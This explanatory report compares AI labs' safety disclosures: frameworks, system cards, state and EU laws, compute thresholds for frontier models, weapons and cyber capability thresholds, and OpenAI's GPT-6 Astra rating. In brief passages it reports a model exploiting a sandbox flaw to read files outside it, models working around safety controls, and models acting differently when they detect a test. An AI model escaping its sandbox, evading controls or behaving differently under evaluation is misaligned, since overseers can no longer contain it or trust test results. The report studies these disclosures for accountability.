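# Why safety disclosures from different AI labs are hard to compare

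## What do AI labs publish about safety, and what would make two disclosures comparable?

AI labs, the companies that develop general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, publish documents about the dangers of their models and what they do to reduce those dangers. These documents may set out policy, report test results, or describe things that went wrong. Labs began publishing them voluntarily, but laws in the European Union and California now require some of these disclosures. Readers use them to judge which lab takes more care and whether each new model is more dangerous than the last. Those judgements are reliable only if the labs use the same words for the same things, which they often don't.

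### The documents

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July. It centres on a table of capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework.

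When AI labs release a model, they publish a system card (some labs call it a model card) that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and covers topics including weapons, hacking, child safety and model welfare. Outside testers sometimes contribute. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drafted a summary of its findings for the system card of the next version, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

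A risk report assesses the danger from a lab's models as a group on a given date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models and actions as of 15 July. Anthropic updated that assessment for the new model in its September system card, so readers need both documents to understand the company's view as of September.

A statutory transparency report is the minimum that a law requires a lab to publish about a new model. California's law on the most advanced models, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), lets a lab publish this information in a system card instead of a separate report. The Fable 5.1 system card contains several of the items the law requires, including a way to contact the company and the kind of output the model produces (text only).

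Incident accounts are the least standardized form of safety disclosure, and can run from a single paragraph to a long post. Anthropic disclosed in the Fable 5.1 card that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

### From a voluntary form to a legal duty

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that gives a model's intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. Accuracy is broken down by group because a face classifier, for example, can work well on average but badly for women with dark skin. Anthropic published the first version of its framework for catastrophic risk in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks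 of this kind, with each company setting its own thresholds.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened experts to advise on a new one. Analysts for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower and said it relied on transparency to ensure safety. The labs' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for this law and for those in New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

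The legislators adopted a form of disclosure that the labs had developed, and left the labs much of their freedom to define their own terms. In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature complained that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient" and called for standardized reporting. The operative clauses are weaker, since they require a large lab to describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds but only encourage disclosures that match industry best practice.

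European obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement starts a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A lab can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what signatories of the safety chapter must do. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its amended text closely follows California's law, according to the law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

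Both state laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. The laws put heavier duties on large frontier developers, which have yearly revenue of about $500 million or more.

| Document | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it and review it yearly | Same | Signatories send it to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
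| System card or transparency report | All frontier developers publish basic facts about a new model; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Same | Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, and publish a summary on the same condition |
| Risk report | No duty to publish one; large developers send the state summaries of risks from internal use, by default every three months | Same | No separate document; signatories update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions |
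| Incident account | All frontier developers report to the state within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Signatories report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Much of what labs report to regulators never reaches the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. The EU's AI Office receives the Model Report almost unredacted, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It can therefore check comparisons that the public cannot.

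### Some vocabulary

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, computing power or further training. Poor elicitation produces a low score, which can make a model look safe.

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of doing something harmful, compared with working without it. A trial can measure this directly by giving the model to some people and not to others. Asking experts for a rating takes less work. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists rate uplift from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the kind of rare insights a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third chemist gave it 0.

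Red-teaming means deliberate attempts, by people or by software, to make a model or its safeguards fail. Labs also use the term more broadly. Anthropic, for example, applied it to an exercise in which biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan how to defend a crop against an engineered disease.

A helpful-only model is a version of a model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. Testers use one because a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses scores zero on it, even if it knows the answer. Most of the people who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 for biological and chemical risks used an earlier helpful-only version, which still refused occasionally.

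### A test for comparability

A reader can compare two disclosures when both describe:

1. the same object (which version of the model, with which safeguards);
2. the same ability, or the same kind of event;
3. a measurement by the same procedure;
4. a result in the same unit;
5. a judgement by the same rule.

A product name does not fully identify what a lab tested. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with identical weights, the numbers that training produces. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organizations get Mythos with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) repeats the arrangement. Anthropic tested sometimes one configuration and sometimes the other, and labeled which it used. Still, the card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in the summary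 but "no safeguards" in the passage on methods. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the tests of the model as an agent left out safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, so those results do not describe how the model would behave for customers. Samwald and colleagues addressed this problem in the Code's glossary, where "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk but refers to a single version in a comparison between models.

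The phrase "catastrophic risk" covers different events in different documents. SB 53 defines it as a risk of contributing to a single incident, of certain kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. In its own framework, Anthropic uses the phrase for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and it addresses the statutory meaning in a separate compliance document. If Anthropic reports low catastrophic risk in its own sense, readers still can't infer how likely an incident with 60 deaths is.

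The same model can score differently when a lab changes how it runs a test. Anthropic recently updated its set-up for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images. Under the old set-up, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, so their order flipped. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which is reasonable for gaps of a few hundredths. But a reader who compared Opus 5's old score with Mythos 5's new one would find a tie, which neither set-up produced.

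Disclosures are hard to compare when they use different units. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (model outputs). If another lab reported 900 such cases without saying how many completions it monitored, readers couldn't tell which model did this more often. Those 900 cases would be 0.009% of 10 million completions, but only 0.00009% of a billion.

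The rule of judgement determines what a lab concludes from a measurement. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. If the cutoff were 0.85, only one of these results would be notable. Rules for doubtful cases matter at least as much. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has passed its threshold for help with known weapons, and it treats its recent models as having passed, as a precaution. A lab that required proof could report from the same evidence that its model was below the threshold.

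A comparison can still be useful when it fails one of the five conditions. If one lab's model had fewer attempts at each question than a rival's but scored higher, the true gap is probably larger than the published one. Readers can only infer this if they know that the number of attempts differed and whether more attempts raise or lower the score.

### Between labs and over time

The test applies both to two labs in the same month and to one lab in two different years, but the difficulties differ. Nobody is required to keep methods consistent between labs. Even a single table in a system card can mix results from different procedures. Anthropic generally takes its figures for other companies' models from those companies or from public leaderboards, but in some cases it runs the tests itself.

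Even a single lab has good reasons to change its definitions over time, since tests become too easy and old thresholds turn out to be vague. Anthropic's framework has gone through nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. A lab can also change a rating because its knowledge has changed. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The new rating does not mean that Anthropic measured a decline in its models' behaviour.

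### Who compares, and for what decision

Regulators compare disclosures to decide whether a lab has met its obligations. The AI Office can demand information, require access to a model or order its recall, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation by a large developer. Hospitals and banks compare products before buying. Researchers look for trends in ability and safeguard quality, and investors want to know how exposed a company is to lawsuits and new rules. Members of the public may be deciding whom to trust or what laws to support.

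Two disclosures can be comparable for one decision but useless for another, because readers need results from different versions of a model. A hospital needs results from the version it will use, with every safeguard switched on. A researcher worried about the theft of model weights needs results from a version without safeguards, because a thief could remove many of them.

### Three explanations for a difference

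Suppose Lab A reports 12 cases in which a model evaded its controls and Lab B reports 4. Lab B may also have had 12 and published only some of them. Or the labs may count differently. If 8 of Lab A's cases happened during tests, and Lab B counts only cases outside tests, both labs have 4 cases outside tests. Or Lab B's models may behave better. This last explanation, which people often assume, needs the most evidence because the other two have to be ruled out first.

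Readers can sometimes tell that a lab has left something out. SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow a lab to redact trade secrets or security details from the documents it must publish, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. But a frontier developer with revenue below the legal threshold does not have to publish a summary of its risk assessments, so the lack of one is not evidence of either danger or safety. Readers can tell that two labs use different definitions only if both labs publish them, and to correct for the difference, readers need the individual cases as well as the totals.

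A single figure can also be both incomplete and unclearly defined. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gave a measure of how often, in automated audits of its behaviour, the model internally treats a situation as a test and lets this shape what it does. The figure was 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argued that confusing wording and incomplete results leave the true prevalence unclear. The eight-point rise may well be real, but a reader of the card cannot be sure what has risen.

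## What counts as a frontier model?

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most advanced AI models of its time. Laws need a more precise definition, and most base it on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act sets a similar threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. Two labs can therefore both say they assessed all their frontier models but mean quite different sets of models. Each lab also has considerable freedom to decide when an updated model is new enough to need its own disclosure.

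### The legal definitions

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) or other material modification by the developer. A company that trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds.

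New York began with different tests. When signed in December 2025, the RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. It also covered models made from these by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. The current text, the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), matches California's on both compute and revenue and no longer mentions cost or distillation.

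Illinois enacted a third law of this kind, SB 315, in July 2026. It uses the same definition of a frontier model, including later fine-tuning. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The EU sorts models into two tiers by the number of operations used to train them. Developers have basic duties on documentation and copyright for models above about 10^23 operations, and heavier duties on testing, risk reduction and incident reporting for those above 10^25. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU's AI Office can also place a smaller model in the upper tier.

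| Law | Compute line for the model | Size test for the developer | Can officials add a smaller model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | No, the Legislature must change the law |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | Same | Not under the definitions |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Same | Not under the definition |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10^25 | None | Yes |

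Outsiders disagree about which models are above the American threshold. CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* put the threshold several orders of magnitude above any current model. That can't be right if Epoch's estimates are even roughly correct, because about fifteen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. But CSIS's list is probably too short, since it leaves out Anthropic, which publishes a compliance document for SB 53. Labs rarely publish their training compute, so estimates are a poor guide to which labs have legal duties.

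### How to estimate training compute

A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula should use the number of active parameters, not the total.

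Training a model with 2×10^11 (200 billion) active parameters on 3×10^13 (30 trillion) tokens takes 6 × 2×10^11 × 3×10^13 = 3.6×10^25 operations. That is above the EU's upper threshold and well below California's. If the lab then uses 7×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.06×10^26, which is above both thresholds.

Someone who doesn't know the number of parameters can start from the hardware instead. Suppose 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, run for 52 days at 40% of that peak. They perform about 3.6×10^25 operations, the same as in the example. The 40% is usually a guess. At 30% the answer would be 2.7×10^25, and at 50% it would be 4.5×10^25. Errors of this size don't matter for a model far from a threshold, but the example model ended up only 6% above California's. An estimate 10% too low would put it at 0.95×10^26, and the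 law wouldn't cover it.

### What the compute count leaves open

Labs now train on large amounts of text generated by other models. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the compute used to generate that text counts. Suppose a larger model with 10^12 active parameters generates 4×10^13 tokens, and the lab keeps three quarters of them to train the example model. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, so producing the text takes 8×10^25 operations. Before any reinforcement learning, the example model has used 3.6×10^25 operations if that compute doesn't count and 1.16×10^26 if it does. The EU AI Act is clearer, because an explanatory recital lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count.

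Distillation makes this problem worse. Training a small model with 10^10 parameters on 10^13 tokens of a larger model's output takes only 6×10^23 operations. This is far below the EU's upper threshold, even if the larger model used 2×10^26 operations and passed on much of its ability. New York's original law explicitly covered distillation. CSIS thinks legislators probably dropped the wording because other techniques could also produce small, powerful models, which a rule about distillation would miss. That objection is reasonable, but without the wording, a distilled model is judged by a compute count that may leave out most of the compute behind its abilities.

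Developers can also merge models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no compute. Say a lab trains a base model with 5×10^25 operations, fine-tunes two copies with 10^25 each, and merges them. Adding the total compute behind each copy gives 1.2×10^26, but this counts the base model twice, and the lab performed only 7×10^25 operations in all. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 and has no rule for merging, so whether the law covers this model depends on how the operations are counted.

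None of these definitions counts the compute a model uses to answer a prompt as training compute. A model may solve hard problems in an hour that it can't solve in a minute, but the extra time doesn't change whether it meets the legal threshold.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute it has itself used or intends to use. A company that uses 4×10^25 operations to fine-tune someone else's 2×10^26-operation model therefore seems to fall outside the definition. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the fine-tuned model because it included any fine-tune of a covered model that used at least 3×10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*.

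### The labs' own definitions

The labs mostly define a frontier model by how its abilities compare with those of other models. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under this definition, the boundary moves whenever someone releases a better model, and each company has to judge how close to the best a model must be to count.

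OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, such as o1 and o3. It also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier, and updates or distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in ability. This is broader than SB 53 in some ways, since a distilled model can qualify however little compute was used to train it. But OpenAI has to decide whether a gain was unexpectedly large.

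Other labs have used numerical thresholds to decide when to test again. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better training methods, or after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and elicitation. Under its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after a sixfold rise or three months of fine-tuning progress. A model whose effective compute rose fivefold in its first two months would have been due for tests at Anthropic but not yet at Google DeepMind. Both companies have since replaced those versions.

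### When is a model new?

SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides what counts as one. New York's rule is nearly the same, although the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a description "in detail". Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications but don't have to publish a framework, so readers may never learn what rule they apply.

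The choice of rule can matter a lot for a model that changes gradually. Suppose a lab adds 5×10^24 operations of training every month to the 1.06×10^26 model from the earlier example, so that each update adds less than 5% to the original total. If the lab reports only single updates of more than 10%, it never has to report, although after six months it has added 28%. If it counts all the training since its last report, it passes 10% and has to report in the third month. Neither rule would require a report after a small amount of training that taught the model something dangerous.

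Another Illinois bill based its exemption on expected danger instead. It waived the new report if the developer didn't reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or critical risks from a model it had already evaluated. This criterion is closer to what readers care about than a percentage of compute is, but the developer makes the forecast before running the tests that could prove it wrong.

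Labs have handled variants inconsistently in practice:

- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model and so would not get one.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model and published its model card about three weeks later.
- OpenAI's deep research, a product built on a version of o3 that browses the web and writes reports, reached paying users in early February 2025. Its system card came out later that month.
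- OpenAI documented GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, in an addendum to the GPT-5 card.
- Anthropic covered Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share their weights but have different safeguards, in one card.

The inconsistency is clearest with higher-effort modes, which let a model spend more compute on each answer. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the existing o3 card because, it said, the underlying model was the same. Less than two months later, Google published a separate model card for its own higher-effort mode, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The extra document isn't evidence that Google tested more carefully. OpenAI's position is defensible if the o3 tests allowed as much compute as o3-pro uses. Otherwise, the o3 results may understate what o3-pro can do.

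All the 2025 cases came before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law would now require a report for a new model like GPT-4.1 if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether or not OpenAI considered it a frontier model. Below that threshold, the lab would still decide for itself whether the model needed a report.

### Models that never leave the lab

A lab's strongest model may be one that the public can't use. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a lab deploys a model, which means letting someone outside the company use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count. A lab can therefore let its staff use a model for months, and let outside testers examine it, without publishing a report. It must publish one if it lets a few selected customers use the model for their own work.

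Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and they must send California summaries of any assessments of that risk. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish assessments of their internal models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists removing that requirement among the changes made to address opposition. As a result, the public can read a lab's policy for its internal models but may see none of the assessment results.

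### What this does to a comparison

Suppose two labs each run five models, count a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and announce that they have assessed "all our frontier models". Lab A has two models above that threshold and Lab B has one. Most of Lab B's customers use a cheap model distilled from its frontier model. Both announcements are true, but the assessed models handle 80% of customers' requests at Lab A and 15% at Lab B.

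Lab B's record isn't necessarily worse. Its largest model, which it tested, may be the only one that could help someone make a weapon. To find out, a reader would need a list of each lab's models and some evidence of what the untested ones can do. If Lab B also has a stronger model that only its staff use, the 15% leaves out the model that matters most for some risks, such as theft of the weights.

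The definitions also affect trends. If Lab B replaces its large model with an equally capable distilled model that falls below the threshold, the number of frontier models it has to report on drops from one to zero, even though its customers are exposed to the same abilities as before.

### Compute, ability or company size?

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before training, when it has planned its training budget but doesn't yet know the model's abilities. Compute is also a rough guide to ability, and counting it is much simpler than testing for every possible danger. California officials must weigh these advantages every year. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, with a preference for ones that are simple, that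 developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. The current threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify, as the disagreement between CSIS and Brookings shows.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he gave the main objection to defining frontier models by size. He said that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that a law aimed at large models could give the public false confidence. He then convened experts, who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the report found fixed limits both too narrow and too broad. They could miss a small model that helps design malware, yet cover a large one used only for business analytics, which might not need scrutiny.

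If a definition is based on ability, someone has to test a model to learn whether the rules require testing it, and a lab that tests badly could conclude that its model is exempt. The EU's combination avoids some of this problem because compute settles most cases and officials can add a smaller model that worries them. California considered letting its attorney general adjust who was covered, but the final law leaves any change to the Legislature. That protects developers from sudden changes in their duties but slows the response if a small model proves dangerous.

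Size tests for companies are meant to spare small firms the cost of compliance. Revenue is fairly easy to check, but it can lag far behind what a company can build. A start-up with $40 million in revenue last year could raise billions from investors and train a model with 3×10^26 operations. SB 53 would require it to publish the basic facts about the model, but not a safety framework or a summary of its risk assessments. New York's original test, which was spending more than $100 million on compute, would probably have covered it. The Future of Privacy Forum had pointed out that the two tests could cover different companies. California's threshold was $100 million in revenue before amendments raised it to $500 million.

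Legislators are still trying other combinations. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover models that cost more than $5 million in compute if their developer spent over $100 million on models in the past year, according to CSIS. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, sets duties by the developer's size, according to the law firm Shumaker in *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. Eight days later, Governor Newsom's office announced proposals for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A rule that applied to every AI company would make the revenue threshold less important, but regulators would still have to decide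 which of a company's models need testing and when a modified model needs testing again.

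## Do the labs' capability thresholds mark the same level of danger?

Most labs use capability thresholds to define how much dangerous ability is too much. These thresholds sound alike but mark different levels of danger. They differ in whom the model would be helping, what the lab compares that help with, and how much harm has to be possible. Some labs have no threshold in areas where others do.

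Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, nine of which contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it still used the 2025 wording when it assessed its GPT-6 Astra model in September. METR described the Meta and xAI frameworks as they stood in December 2025, and either company may have changed its text since.

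The names of the levels can mislead. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels", but the one for biology concerns attackers with modest resources, which is closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. Google DeepMind also has "tracked capability levels" for significant harm that falls short of severe. Anthropic doesn't rank its thresholds by name.

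### Biological and chemical weapons

A complete threshold would specify who gets help, what they could do with it, how much help they get, what baseline the lab compares that help with, and what harm could follow. Few published thresholds cover all five.

| Lab and level | Who gets help | To do what | How much help | Compared with | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known threats | "Meaningful" | Tools available in 2021 | Not in the threshold itself |
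| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody, if the model runs the equipment itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new one from start to finish | "Enable" | Not stated | For a new threat, comparable to the most dangerous class of agents |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain weapons, and deploy them | "Significantly help" | Not stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
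| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design and deploy new weapons | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts | The best AI models of 2023 | As bad as COVID-19, or worse |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out "reference scenarios" | "Uplift" | No generative AI | Significant but not severe |
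| Google DeepMind, critical level | Same | Same | "Uplift" | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, outcome 1 | Actors with low or moderate skill | Use known medium-impact weapons | "Uniquely enable" | Not stated | Could be enough for a catastrophe |
| Meta, outcome 2 | Highly skilled actors | Use biological weapons as powerful as known high-impact agents | "Uniquely enable" | Not stated | Same |
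| Meta, outcome 3 | Highly skilled actors with extensive resources | Develop biological weapons with new abilities | "Uniquely enable" | Not stated | Same |

xAI covers these weapons under "malicious use". It relies more heavily than most labs on benchmark scores, according to METR, so its thresholds don't break down in the same way.

The closest match is between OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, since both concern people with basic technical training. But some models would meet only one of them. For example, a model might be able to guide a biology graduate through making a known agent but be no help with spreading it. As worded, OpenAI's threshold would include this model because it covers creating a threat, while Anthropic's would not because it also requires help with deploying the weapon.

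The labs also measure a model's help against different baselines. Suppose that out of 100 similar teams attempting a difficult piece of laboratory work, 4 would succeed with the tools of 2021, 10 with the best AI models of 2023, and 14 with a new model. The new model multiplies the success rate by 3.5 from the 2021 baseline, but only by 1.4 from the 2023 one. A lab could reasonably call the first gain "meaningful" and dismiss the second. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021. Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, which is close to OpenAI's today but rises whenever other technology, such as laboratory equipment, gets better.

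The baseline can shift again when a lab decides whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do, reasoning that its own release adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to say so publicly, keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Two labs could therefore agree that their models had crossed a threshold but protect them differently because one released its model later.

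The thresholds are vaguest about how much help a model must give. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't attach a number to "meaningful", "significantly" or "uplift". Anthropic's "functionally substitute" is more demanding and somewhat clearer. It means the model has to do for a team what would otherwise take one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example of that number.

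Microsoft and OpenAI use the label "Critical" for different levels of danger. Under Microsoft's framework, as quoted by METR, a model that made a known attack significantly easier for a low-skilled person to carry out would rate Critical. OpenAI would rate the same model High, because its Critical level requires either a new threat or a model that can carry out the whole process without human involvement.

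### Cyberattack

The labs differ more over cyberattacks than over weapons. OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do to particular kinds of target, Google DeepMind's describes the harm that might result, and Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. OpenAI's wording refers to zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, and to hardened systems, which have extra defences against attack.

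| Lab and level | Who gets help | What the model can do | How much | Compared with | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Enough to remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Existing bottlenecks | Not in the threshold itself |
| OpenAI, Critical | Nobody has to guide the model | Build working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or plan and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Full automation | Not stated | Not in the threshold itself |
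| Google DeepMind, critical level | Not stated | Assist "high impact cyber attacks" | "Sufficient uplift" | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | No threshold | | | | |
| Meta | Depends on the scenario | Make a threat scenario possible | "Uniquely enable" | Not stated | Could be enough for a catastrophe |

xAI includes cyber weapons under malicious use. Anthropic's omission is recent, since METR listed cyber operations among the threats covered by the version in force in December 2025. The gap doesn't show that Anthropic ignores the danger, since it covers some legal requirements in separate documents and Fable's safeguards block risky cybersecurity work.

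### The case of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said publicly for the first time that a model might have reached its Critical threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that level for Astra, which was still in development. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later.

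A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find zero-day flaws and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
2. Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for a cyberattack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the rating in terms close to the first condition. The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas or directing the research. Astra built a working attack on a web browser after 29 hours. When the experts found that this copy lacked some normal protections, they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate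 test on a hardened operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

The benchmark results suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into attacks. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because Astra had seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one from memory. OpenAI then built a version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two zero-days during the test.

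Irregular, an outside security lab, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and Astra's successes included zero-day attacks affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

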